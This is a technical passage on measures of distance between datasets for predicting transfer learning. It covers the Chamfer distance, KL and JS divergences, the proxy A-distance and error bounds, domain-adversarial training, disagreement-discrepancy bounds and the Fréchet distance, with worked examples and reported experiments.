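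For transfer, the target-to-source distance measures how unfamiliar the target data would be to a model trained on the source, while the source-to-target distance measures how much of the source has no counterpart in the target. Suppose the team at the junction considers a large source collection that includes many similar junctions and hundreds of hours of motorway driving. Every junction recording has a close neighbour in the collection, so the target-to-source distance is small. The motorway recordings make the source-to-target distance large, which inflates the sum.

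The evidence suggests that a source's breadth should count little against it. *Factors of Influence for Transfer Learning across Diverse Appearance Domains* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2021) reports more than 2,000 transfer experiments on images ranging from street scenes to underwater photographs. Sources that included the target's kind of image gave the best results, and using a source much broader than the target did only a little harm. This is a reason to choose sources by the target-to-source distance alone.

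A one-sided distance is an average with one term per data point, so it also shows how much each point contributes. The team could list the junction recordings farthest from anything in the source and look at what they have in common.

### Distorted images

Vashist and colleagues tested whether the measure detects damage to images by distorting 5,000 photographs from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images. They compressed each photograph with a neural network, added random noise to the compressed version and turned it back into an image. They then compared the distorted set with the originals on features from DINOv2, a vision network, using the three nearest neighbours. Chamfer-Fidelity rose steadily from 31.38 to 34.96 as the standard deviation of the noise grew from 0.10 to 0.225.

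Precision, a rival measure, stayed at 1.00 throughout. It is the share of test images that fall inside at least one ball, where each ball is centred on a real image and reaches to that image's third-nearest real neighbour. An image can deteriorate a good deal and still fall inside a ball, in which case its score doesn't change.

The test put precision at a disadvantage, though, because the reference set contained the original of every distorted image, so each distorted image started near the centre of a ball. A generator's images have no originals, and in the same paper precision ranged from 0.08 to 0.35 across generators. The experiment is better evidence that the Chamfer distance registers gradual change than that precision generally misses visible damage. Vashist and colleagues also did not check whether any classifier did worse on the distorted images, so we don't know what the 11% rise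 in the score means for a model's performance.

### Sample size and the need for a baseline

Another experiment used real photographs in place of generated ones. The reference set was 10,000 images from ImageNet, and the test set was 10,000, 30,000 or 50,000 other ImageNet images. On features from Inception-v3, an older image classifier, Chamfer-Coverage improved from 10.57 to 9.56 as the test set grew. Chamfer-Fidelity stayed at about 10.6 because the reference set did not grow.

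Vashist and colleagues consider this a strength because a denser sample covers the reference images better, but it is a problem when comparing datasets. The two samples came from the same distribution in every case, and size alone changed the score by almost 10%. A team comparing candidate sources of different sizes should draw the same number of points from each, or the largest will gain an advantage unrelated to how similar it is.

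The experiment also gives a baseline of about 10.6, the distance between two samples of real photographs from the same collection. It isn't zero because even similar photographs are some way apart in a space with so many dimensions. More data lowers the distance very slowly. If every fivefold increase cut it by another 10%, halving it would take roughly 40,000 times as many images. A score of 11 on these features is therefore close to the best possible, but a reader couldn't tell that without the baseline. For any Chamfer distance, a similar baseline can be found by splitting one of the datasets at random and computing the distance between the halves, with the same number of points as in the main comparison.

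The baseline distance between real photographs depends on the features used, and so does whether a generator's images match it. On Inception-v3 features, 10,000 images from the generator iMF-XL/2 had a Chamfer-Fidelity of 10.50, which means they were no farther from real photographs than other real photographs are. On DINOv2 features, the same generator's images were on average 33.72 from the nearest of 100,000 real photographs. Real photographs were only 26.80 from the nearest of 50,000, even though a smaller reference set makes distances larger.

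### How often a point occurs

Because the Chamfer distance uses only nearest neighbours, it does not directly reflect an increase in how common one kind of data is. Vashist and colleagues tested this with 50,000 ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes. They steadily raised the share that came from 100 of the classes and compared each version with a sample of 10,000 spread evenly across the classes.

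| Share from the 100 favoured classes | Images per class in the other 900 | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (even) | 50 | 10.09 |
| 50% | 28 | 10.26 |
| 80% | 11 | 10.69 |
| 90% | 6 | 11.14 |

The score moved in the right direction, probably because the typical reference image was farther from its nearest neighbour as images from the 900 classes became scarce (middle column). But when the favoured classes made up half the data, five times their fair share, the score had risen by less than 2%. With millions of images in every class, it would hardly have moved. The Fréchet distance, which compares averages and spreads, rose from 0.76 to 26.64 over the same range. Chamfer-Fidelity stayed within 0.03 of its starting value because every image was still a real photograph with real neighbours.

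Removing entire classes had a larger effect. With 50,000 images from only 100 of the 1,000 classes, Chamfer-Coverage was 12.99. Fidelity again barely changed, so someone who computed only that direction would not notice that 90% of the classes were missing.

Whether insensitivity to frequency is a fault depends on the use. A model trained on a source with few night scenes may do badly at night, even if each night scene in the target has a near neighbour among those few. But if the developer plans to rebalance the source before training, its current proportions matter less than whether it contains the right scenes.

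Density-aware variants, which Friedman and colleagues mention in passing, try to restore the missing information. One approach counts how many points share the same nearest neighbour and gives each of them only a fraction of a match. For example, {0, 0, 0, 1} and {0, 1, 1, 1} have an ordinary Chamfer distance of zero. The three zeros in the first set share the single zero in the second, so each gets a third of a match and a penalty of two thirds. The 1 in the first set doesn't share its match, so it has no penalty. The average penalty is 0.5 in both directions. This approach works best when the datasets are the same size. If one is ten times larger, its points have to share neighbours even when the proportions are identical, so the penalty needs a correction.

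Averaging over several neighbours is a weaker remedy. Vashist and colleagues kept the test set at 50,000 images but filled it with five copies each of 10,000 images, and Chamfer-Coverage with three neighbours rose from 10.09 to 10.53. The three nearest neighbours were copies of one image, so the score was almost the same as the one-neighbour score for 10,000 different images.

### Labels

The ordinary Chamfer distance ignores labels, so it is zero for the temperature lists from Bergen and Seville, which contain the same inputs with different labels. If both datasets use the same set of labels, one can search for each point's nearest neighbour only among points with the same label. A Bergen temperature of 20 degrees labelled "warm" would then be compared only with Seville's "warm" temperatures, the lowest of which might be 25, and the distance would no longer be zero. Vashist and colleagues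 similarly measure how far each generated image is from the nearest real image of its class, but they do so to find classes for which a generator produces poor images. The approach fails when source and target have different classes, as they often do in transfer learning.

### Cost

A direct computation compares every point in one dataset with every point in the other. For 3D shapes, Fan and colleagues point out that a search tree can skip most of these comparisons, and that the searches for different points can run in parallel. Search trees lose most of their advantage in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, but graphics processors can do the full set of comparisons quickly. In tests by Vashist and colleagues, comparing 100,000 points with another 100,000, each with 2,048 features, took 4.2 seconds, while the Fréchet distance took 26 seconds and precision and recall took 52, all excluding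 the time to compute the features. If the time grows with the number of comparisons, a million points on each side would take about seven minutes, so computing time is seldom a reason to avoid the measure.

### Evidence on transfer

Few studies have tested a Chamfer distance as a predictor of transfer, and their results are mixed. *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* has the most direct test. It tested the target-to-source direction, which it called Image Domain Similarity, and measured how well it predicted transfer with a rank correlation that gives extra weight to the top of the ranking. In the table, a positive number means that smaller distances went with better transfer, and the benefit of pre-training is the gain over a network that starts from random weights.

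| What differed from the source | Correlation with final accuracy | Correlation with benefit of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Images and task | −0.26 | 0.65 |
| Images only | −0.05 | 0.26 |
| Task only | 0.38 | −0.53 |

The 0.65 was the best average for any single distance between images in that setting, ahead of the Fréchet distance at 0.59. But the Chamfer distance was the weakest of the five distances when only the images differed, such as between photographs and sketches of the same 345 kinds of object. It did worst when the researchers varied the task by removing classes from the target, where the Fréchet distance reached 0.93. The negative figure is probably because removing classes makes a task easier, whereas the average distance to the source depends on which images remain. This pattern makes the Chamfer distance hard to rely on, because a developer rarely knows in advance which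 kind of difference will matter.

The study also held each source fixed and ranked the targets, so the correlation of 0.65 indicates how well the distance identifies the targets that would gain most from a given source. It doesn't show that the distance can pick the best source for a given target, which is what the junction team needs to know.

Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, tested transfer from a source dataset of 436 simulated cars to four target datasets. Their networks predict the air pressure and friction on a car's surface, which otherwise takes hours of physical simulation. For every target car, they found the closest source car by Chamfer distance. As a baseline, they used the distance from new cars in the source dataset to the closest training car, which was typically 0.0183 body lengths.

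They then fine-tuned five networks on ten simulations from each target and compared them with networks trained from scratch on the same ten. With three predicted quantities (pressure, friction and drag), there are 15 comparisons per target. The zero-shot column below gives the five networks' average pressure error before fine-tuning. A network that predicted zero everywhere would have an error of 1.

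| Target | Median distance to closest source car | Zero-shot error | Fine-tuning beat training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivAerNet++ (road cars) | 0.020 | 1.03 | 9 of 15 |
| SHIFT-SUV (sport utility vehicles) | 0.022 | 0.79 | 5 of 15 |
| WindsorML (simplified bodies) | 0.034 | 0.95 | 4 of 15 |
| AhmedML (simplified bodies) | 0.036 | 1.27 | 5 of 15 |

The closest target gained most often from pre-training, but it also had the second-highest zero-shot error. The sport utility vehicles were nearly as close to the source, yet gained no more often than the simplified bodies. Four targets are too few to establish or rule out a correlation. Nerrise and colleagues plausibly attribute the poor fit to other differences between the datasets, in simulation software, scale and air speed. The same shape can therefore have different pressures in different datasets, a form of concept shift that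 no distance between shapes can reflect.

They also tried using the distance to select source data. During fine-tuning they mixed in source simulations to prevent forgetting, chosen either at random or with a preference for cars close to the target. Across two networks, four targets and two training rules, the preference for close cars lowered the pressure error on the target in six of 16 comparisons and raised it in eight, never by more than 0.009.

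## The proxy A-distance and other divergences

The Chamfer distance depends only on nearest neighbours, so it hardly changes when one kind of data becomes more common. Divergences compare how probable the same data are under two distributions, so a change in frequency affects them directly.

### Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Let P be the target distribution and Q the source distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

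KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*x*) log₂ (P(*x*) / Q(*x*))

The ratio shows how much more often *x* occurs in the target than in the source, and the sum averages its logarithm over the target. Suppose half the road users at the team's junction are cyclists and half are cars, while a source collection has 10% cyclists and 90% cars. The divergence is

0.5 log₂(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.9) = 1.161 − 0.424 = 0.737

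With source and target swapped, the divergence is 0.531. If the source had no cyclists, the first ratio would have a zero in the denominator and the divergence would be infinite, even if only one road user in a million at the junction were a cyclist.

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids infinities by comparing both distributions with their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

In the example, M has 30% cyclists and 70% cars, and the JS divergence is 0.147. The JS divergence is the same in both directions and lies between 0 and 1. Its square root is a metric, as Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) note in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*.

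The drawback is that the JS divergence saturates at 1 whenever two distributions don't overlap, however near or far apart they are, so it can't rank sources that don't overlap with the target. If every car in the target drives at 30 km/h, a source where every car drives at 31 km/h and one where every car drives at 130 km/h both have a divergence of 1.

### Why probabilities are hard to estimate

Both formulas require probabilities, but a dataset contains only points. One could estimate the probabilities by dividing the space into cells and counting the points in each. This works well with one feature and ten cells. With the 32 features that Westny and colleagues used for traffic scenes, ten cells per feature make 10³² cells, and even a million scenes would leave nearly all of them empty. Two random halves of the same dataset might share few occupied cells, so their estimated JS divergence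 would be close to 1 although they come from the same distribution. Westny and colleagues avoided this problem by reducing each dataset to the mean and spread of its vectors, which discards finer structure.

The variation distance is an extreme case of the same problem. It is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of data. To estimate it from two samples, one can choose the set that contains exactly the points in the first sample. If the features are continuous, this set contains none of the second sample, so the estimate is 2, the maximum, for any two samples.

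### Counting only the differences a model could use

An ordinary classifier could not pick out that set of isolated points. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues built on this observation in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006) and developed it further in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). Their distance counts only differences that the class of models in use could detect.

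Let H be a class of classifiers that answer 0 or 1, such as all linear classifiers. The H-divergence between source S and target T is

d_H(S, T) = 2 max |P_S(*h*(*x*) = 1) − P_T(*h*(*x*) = 1)|

where the maximum is over all classifiers *h* in H. For a single feature and classifiers that only apply a threshold, this is twice the gap that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures. Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke had introduced the general form in 2004 as the A-distance, to detect changes in streams of data. (The review by Stolte and colleagues also lists a different measure, from 2021, under the name H-divergence.)

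Restricting the class H makes it possible to estimate the distance from samples. The estimate approaches the true value as the samples grow, provided H has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with 1,600 features has a VC dimension of 1,601.

The choice of H also determines which differences between datasets the distance can detect, as Zhao and colleagues show with two extremes. If H contains only the classifier that always outputs 0 and the one that always outputs 1, the distance between any two datasets is zero. If H contains every possible classifier, the H-divergence is the variation distance.

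### From classifier error to distance

To compute the distance, one labels every source point 0 and every target point 1, using equal numbers of each, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If its error is ε, then

proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2ε)

The formula follows from the definition. Suppose the classifier mislabels a share *a* of the source points as "target" and a share *b* of the target points as "source". With equal numbers of source and target points, its error is ε = (*a* + *b*)/2. It labels a share 1 − *b* of the target points and a share *a* of the source points "target", a difference of 1 − *a* − *b* = 1 − 2ε. The definition doubles this difference, which gives 2(1 − 2ε).

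| Error ε | Proxy A-distance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | the classifier does no better than guessing |
| 0.25 | 1 | it is right three times in four |
| 0 | 2 | it separates the datasets perfectly |

Two mistakes can inflate the proxy A-distance. The first is to measure the classifier's error on its training points, which a flexible classifier may memorise, instead of on held-out points. The second is to use samples of unequal size. If the source has nine times as many points as the target, a classifier that always predicts "source" has an error of only 0.1, which the formula turns into a distance of 1.6 even if both datasets come from the same distribution.

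The distance is called a "proxy" because finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general, so researchers train one with a smoother loss instead. If that classifier makes more errors than the best one would, the computed distance is too small.

In the 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues used this distance to compare three ways of representing words for part-of-speech tagging. The source was 100 labelled sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the target was abstracts of biomedical articles. They estimated the distance using 500,000 unlabelled words from each domain.

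| Representation | Training loss on source | Proxy A-distance | Error on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| 200 random combinations of them | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| 200 combinations from structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Structural correspondence learning represents features by how often they occur alongside a few features common in both kinds of text. It gave the smallest distance and the lowest error. The random combinations gave the second-smallest distance, only slightly larger, but the highest error, more than twice that of structural correspondence learning, because they had destroyed the information needed to label words in either kind of text. The original features transferred fairly well even though their distance was 1.796, which corresponds to a classifier that identifies the source of a word about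 95% of the time.

### The bound on target error

The experiment suggests that distance matters only in combination with error on the source. The 2010 paper by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues makes the combination exact:

ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

The left side is the error of a classifier *h* on the target. The right side has three terms:

- ε_S(*h*) is its error on the source, which a developer can measure.
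- d_HΔH is the divergence computed on regions where two classifiers from H disagree. It is based on disagreements because an error is itself a disagreement, between a classifier and the correct labels.
- λ is the joint error, the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is large when no classifier in H suits both datasets.

For instance, if the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 0.20 and λ is 0.03, the target error is at most 28%.

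The proof takes three steps. Let *h*\* be the classifier that achieves the joint error λ.

1. On the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. So the target error of *h* is at most the target error of *h*\* plus their disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of the divergence, their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most ½ d_HΔH.
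3. On the source, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. So their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the source error of *h*, half the divergence, and the two errors of *h*\*, which sum to λ.

In practice the divergence comes from samples, so the full theorem adds an allowance for sampling error:

4 √((2*d* log(2*m*) + log(2/δ)) / *m*)

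Here *d* is the VC dimension of H, *m* is the number of unlabelled points from each dataset, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. Ben-David and colleagues illustrated the theory with Amazon reviews, where a linear classifier with 1,600 word features decides whether a review is positive. They had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product category. With 5,000, the allowance is about 9.7, while an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the allowance to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million reviews per category.

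They left the allowance and λ out of their comparison and found that the rest of the formula had the same shape as the measured errors. With clothing reviews as the target, more distant source categories gave higher errors. But even without the formula's other terms, the distances for books and DVDs were well above one half, which is about the error from guessing when positive and negative reviews are equally common. The comparison also used only one target and at most four sources, too few to say much about how well the distance ranks sources in general.

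### Why the bound doesn't make the distance a predictor

The survey *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits this kind of theory with justifying the use of divergences to estimate transfer. That justification is weaker than it looks, because the bound is only an upper limit on the error. The source with the lower limit may produce the worse model. For example, one source could have a limit of 60% and produce a model with an error of 6%, while another has a limit of 28% and produces a model with an error of 27%.

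The proxy A-distance, the usual estimate of the divergence, doesn't give an upper limit on target error. The bound is guaranteed only if the divergence term is at least as large as d_HΔH, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that the proxy A-distance is at most d_H, which is at most d_HΔH. Adding half the proxy A-distance to the source error may therefore give a figure below the true target error.

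Nobody can compute λ without target labels. In the Amazon study, Ben-David and colleagues assumed that it was negligible, which is plausible for reviews, since "excellent" is praise for both a book and a frying pan. They also observed that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to transfer a model.

The assumption hides the most serious failure, concept shift. Suppose the source is a set of cat and dog photographs, and the target is the same photographs with the two labels swapped. Every distance computed from inputs alone is zero, but a model that is perfect on the source is wrong about every photograph in the target. Every classifier is wrong about each photograph under exactly one of the two labellings, so λ is 1, which is the only reason the bound still holds.

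Suppose a model is 95% accurate with the original labels and therefore 5% accurate with the swapped ones. A method that uses only inputs must predict the same accuracy in both cases, and its best compromise, 50%, is wrong by 45 points in either case. The same limit applies to training, because making inputs look alike does not supply the missing labels (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026, a text on the theory of deep learning). However, ten labelled target photographs would almost always be enough to tell 95% accuracy from 5%.

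The distance can also be large when a model transfers well. Suppose every source photograph has an agency's watermark in the corner and no target photograph does. A classifier that can detect the watermark separates the datasets perfectly, so the proxy A-distance is 2 and the bound exceeds 100%. Yet a model that ignores the corner is just as accurate on the target as on the source. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) points out that bounds of this kind are uninformative whenever some classifier in the class separates the datasets perfectly. This happens more often with more powerful classifiers.

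A harmful watermark can give a smaller distance than a harmless one. Suppose each dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and only the source cats have the watermark. A model may learn to recognise cats by the watermark and then label every target photograph a dog, which makes it wrong half the time. But because the source dogs look just like the target dogs, the best classifier for telling the datasets apart has an error of 0.25, so the distance is 1 instead of 2. The proxy A-distance is also a poor guide to accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet, as a later section shows.

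### Identical features, opposite labels

The bound also inspired a way of training models. To reduce the divergence, a developer can train a network whose features make source and target look the same. In domain-adversarial training, one part of the network learns the task and another learns to tell source from target. Training adjusts the features to improve performance on the task while making source and target harder to tell apart. This requires no target labels.

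Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which such training succeeds completely and the model fails completely. The inputs are single numbers:

- The source is spread evenly between −1 and 0. The label is 1 above −½ and 0 below it.
- The target is spread evenly between 1 and 2. The label is 1 below 1½ and 0 above it.

A classifier that answers 1 between −½ and 1½ labels every point in both datasets correctly. If the network adds 1 to every source point and subtracts 1 from every target point, both datasets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and any distance between the two sets of points is zero. But the source label is now 1 in the upper half of that range, and the target label is 1 in the lower half. The source and target errors of any classifier on the shifted points therefore add up to 1, so one that is perfect on the source gets every target point wrong.

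The learned transformation reduced the divergence term in the bound from its largest possible value to 0, but it raised λ from 0 to 1. A developer can see the drop in divergence but not the rise in λ.

If the network instead replaced each target point *x* with 2 − *x*, the two datasets would again match exactly, and this time their labels would match too. Nothing in the unlabelled target data shows which of the two transformations is right.

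Label shift makes the problem harder to avoid. Zhao and colleagues proved that, for a task with two classes,

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (√JS(labels) − √JS(features))²

where the first JS divergence compares the label proportions in the two datasets and the second compares the features. (The inequality applies when the first is at least as large as the second.) If the features match perfectly, the errors must add up to at least half the JS divergence between the label proportions. For one dataset with 50% of its labels positive and another with 10%, that divergence is 0.147, so the errors add up to at least 7.3%.

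A simple count gives a much higher minimum. If the features have the same distribution in both datasets, any classifier labels the same share of points positive in both. If that share is 50%, the classifier could label the first dataset perfectly, but it would get at least 40% of the second wrong. Changing the share can move errors from one dataset to the other, but the two error rates still add up to at least 40%.

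Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks on three collections of digits whose label proportions differ. In all four source–target pairs, target accuracy rose within ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. Their theory predicts this pattern, although long training can also reduce target accuracy for other reasons. In response to the result, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proposed methods that allow for different label proportions and match the features within each class.

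### What no algorithm can guarantee

Researchers often deal with the missing labels by assuming covariate shift, meaning that the same input has the same label in both datasets. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that this assumption adds little.

In their main example, the inputs are closely spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points form the source and all have label 0, while the even-numbered points form the target and all have label 1. Each classifier assigns 1 below a threshold and 0 above it, so two classifiers can disagree only on an interval. Any interval contains almost the same share of the source points as of the target points, so the divergence is close to zero. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both datasets, so no point has two labels. Yet a classifier trained on the source assigns 0 almost everywhere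 and misclassifies nearly the whole target.

A better algorithm can't solve this. Suppose a second target has the same even points, all labelled 0. A learner with labelled source data and unlabelled target data receives the same information in both cases, so whatever it predicts, its errors on the two targets add up to 100%. Therefore, for any algorithm and any amount of data, there is a target on which the error is at least 50% with probability at least one half. With a similar construction, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues showed that covariate shift and a small λ aren't enough either if the divergence is large. A small divergence and a small λ are enough together, and covariate shift can't replace either of them.

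The paper also tests a popular remedy, giving more weight to source points that resemble the target. Suppose the source is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and its labels are 1 except on a short stretch near the upper end, where they are 0. The target lies entirely in the still shorter stretch after that, where the source labels are 1 again. The best single threshold for the source labels this final stretch 0, because getting it wrong produces the fewest errors. Reweighting changes that label to 1, which takes the target error from 100% to 0% if the target labels are 1, as in the source, and from 0% to 100% if they are 0. The divergence is the same in both cases, and λ is small in both.

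All these examples rely on labels chosen to make the learner fail. Real labels seldom alternate between neighbouring points, and Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues wrote in their 2006 paper that they did not expect such cases in realistic problems. The theorems rule out a guarantee based on inputs alone, but only experiments can show how often a distance works on real datasets.

### Distances that depend on the loss

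The H-divergence was designed for classification, but the team at the junction predicts positions in metres. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the idea to other ways of measuring error. Their discrepancy distance is

disc(P, Q) = max |L_P(*h*, *h*′) − L_Q(*h*, *h*′)|

where L_P(*h*, *h*′) is the average loss between the predictions of two models on inputs from P, and the maximum is over all pairs of models in the class. If the loss counts classification errors, this is half of d_HΔH. If it is squared error, the distance applies to regression.

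Suppose each model multiplies its input by a number between −1 and 1, and the loss is squared error. Two models with multipliers *w* and *w*′ then differ by (*w* − *w*′)²*x*² on input *x*, which is at most 4*x*². The discrepancy is therefore four times the difference between the datasets' average squared inputs. A dataset where every input is 1 and a dataset where half are 1 and half are −1 have a discrepancy of zero, because no two of these models disagree more on one dataset than on the other.

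Mansour and colleagues also proved a bound that replaces λ with the error of the best target model on the target and the disagreement between the best source model and the best target model. In an extreme case where there is only one model, its error is 10% on both datasets, and the discrepancy between them is zero, the earlier bound gives 30% and theirs gives 10%. In other cases the earlier bound can be lower. Both bounds contain a term that depends on target labels. Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014) later obtained more favourable bounds in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, with a method that does not rely on one fixed set of weights for the source points.

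### Testing one model instead of a whole class

These distances are pessimistic and hard to compute because they take the maximum over all pairs of models. A developer usually wants to know only about the model they have already trained. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) uses a discrepancy that holds one classifier fixed, and Rosenfeld and Garg turned the same idea into a practical bound on target error. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on the source and disagree with it on the target. The disagreement discrepancy is the critic's disagreement with the model on the target minus its disagreement on the source. The bound is the sum of the model's source error, this discrepancy and a small allowance for sampling.

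The critic represents a possible set of true labels. If a simple critic can agree with the model on the source and disagree with it on most of the target, the model might be wrong about most of the target. If no simple critic can do this, high error would require the true labels to follow a complicated rule. The bound holds if the critic disagrees with the model at least as much as the true labels do. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that some such assumption is unavoidable.

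The watermark inflates the bound less here. Suppose it is the only difference between the datasets, there are equal numbers of cats and dogs, and the critic is linear. The critic can use the watermark to shift all its target predictions towards "cat", but it can't reverse every prediction. It then disagrees with the model on about half the target photographs, so the bound on error is around 50% instead of 100%, which is still far too high for a harmless watermark.

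In *ODD* (2025), Mishra and Liu identified a flaw in the critic's training, which rewards both agreeing and disagreeing with the model where source and target overlap. They use a classifier that separates source from target to find target points that look like source points, and they give disagreement on those points less weight. On a range of image datasets and one collection of online comments, they compared methods that predict accuracy without target labels. A prediction is valid if it doesn't exceed the true accuracy.

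| Method | Mean absolute error (points) | Valid predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the model's own confidence (ATC) | 6.6 | 29% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg, critic trained on features | 28.4 | 100% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg, critic trained on class scores | 15.3 | 99% |
| Mishra and Liu, critic trained on class scores | 11.9 | 93% |

The confidence-based estimate is the most accurate on average, but it overestimates accuracy about 70% of the time. The only method that was always valid differed from the true accuracy by 28 points on average, too large an error for many decisions about whether to use a model.

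These figures exclude models from domain-adversarial training. For those models, the share of valid predictions with class scores fell to 75% for Rosenfeld and Garg's method and 73% for Mishra and Liu's. Mishra and Liu explain that such training can remove information about the target from the features, which makes the datasets appear to overlap more than they do. Zhao and colleagues' example illustrates this problem, and these results show it in real networks.

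The bounds also depend on finding a critic that disagrees enough, because a critic that disagrees too little gives a bound that is too low. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the training losses in both studies can fail to produce the most disagreeing critic even with unlimited data. Their replacement loss gave a larger disagreement in almost 80% of the cases they tested.

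In practice, all three studies assume the labelling rule is the same in source and target, so their methods would still fail if the labels were swapped. Some recent theory compares joint distributions of inputs and labels instead. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) does so because matching the inputs isn't enough when some classes are much rarer than others. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) bounds the target error using the chi-square divergence (a relative of KL) between the source and target joint distributions.

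Such a distance reflects concept shift, but computing it requires target labels. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* replaces the missing labels with pseudo-labels, which are a model's predictions. For the cat and dog photographs with swapped labels, a model trained on the source would predict the original labels for the target, so the estimated distance would again be zero.

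## The Fréchet distance and maximum mean discrepancy

Computing a proxy A-distance requires training a classifier for every pair of datasets. The Fréchet distance and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) need no further training once each data point has a feature vector. Both summarize each dataset and measure how far apart the summaries are, but MMD's summary can be much more detailed.

### The Fréchet formula

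Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the average feature vectors of two datasets. Let Σ₁ and Σ₂ be their covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. The Fréchet distance is

F = ‖*m*₁ − *m*₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, whose standard deviations in the two datasets are σ₁ and σ₂, this becomes

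F = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

Suppose road users at the team's junction average 30 km/h with a standard deviation of 10, and those in a source collection average 34 km/h with a standard deviation of 13. Then F = 4² + 3² = 25.

With several features, the covariance term also reflects correlations between them. For example, two datasets might each have two features, all with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the features have a correlation of 0.6 in one dataset and −0.6 in the other, F is 0.8, entirely because the correlations differ.

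*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces the formula to a 1957 paper by Maurice Fréchet. The distance, now called the 2-Wasserstein distance, is the smallest root-mean-square gap that can be achieved by pairing up the values of two distributions. For two Gaussian distributions, the formula above gives the square of this distance. For other distributions it gives only a lower bound on the square, as Gelbrich proved in 1990.

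The true value can be far above that limit. Suppose speeds in one dataset follow a bell curve with mean 30 km/h and standard deviation 10 km/h, while in a second dataset, half the road users travel at exactly 20 km/h and half at exactly 40 km/h. The means and standard deviations match, so F is 0. But turning the first dataset into the second means changing speeds by about 6.4 km/h (root mean square), so the squared 2-Wasserstein distance is about 40.

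Researchers usually report F without taking the square root, so doubling a shift in the mean quadruples its contribution to F. In image research, they most often compute it on 2,048 features from the classifier Inception-v3 and call the result the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID).

### Two pentagons

Vashist and colleagues illustrate the blind spot with two small sets of points in a plane. The first contains the five corners of a regular pentagon, each at distance 1 from the centre. The second contains the five corners of a larger pentagon, rotated by 36 degrees, and one point at the centre. The sets share no points and are visibly different.

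Both sets have their average at the centre. The corners of the second pentagon are √5/2 ≈ 1.118 from the centre, which would give it a larger spread, but the extra point in the middle brings the spread back down. Both covariance matrices have 5/8 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so the Fréchet distance is 0. (The Chamfer distance is above zero.)

Better features don't remove this problem, because it comes from reducing each dataset to a mean and covariance. It matters for transfer when a model depends on something they leave out. For example, a forecaster trained on the bell curve of speeds has seen many road users at 30 km/h, but the dataset with only two speeds has none.

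### Scores of real photographs

Vashist and colleagues also computed the FID between random subsets of real ImageNet training photographs and the full training set of 1.2 million. If FID measured only the difference between the underlying distributions, every score would be about zero.

| Photographs in subset | FID | FID × number of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.13 | 41,300 |
| 30,000 | 1.37 | 41,100 |
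| 50,000 | 0.85 | 42,500 |

The right-hand column is almost constant, so the score is close to 41,000/N, where N is the number of photographs in the subset. A straight line fitted to the three scores against 1/N gives about 0.01 for an infinitely large sample, so nearly all of the 4.13 is sample-size bias.

The bias arises because the formula squares estimation errors. Two samples of 100 points from the same distribution, with one feature of variance 1, have slightly different means, and the squared difference between them averages 0.02. Squared differences can't be negative, so they add up instead of cancelling. With Inception features, such errors accumulate over 2,048 means and about 2.1 million distinct entries in the covariance matrix.

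Vashist and colleagues instead conclude from the table that a low FID doesn't prove that a generator covers the full range of real images, since 10,000 photographs, less than 1% of ImageNet, achieve a score that would normally count as very good. Their conclusion is correct, but these scores are weak evidence for it, because a random subset contains every common kind of image in roughly the right proportions.

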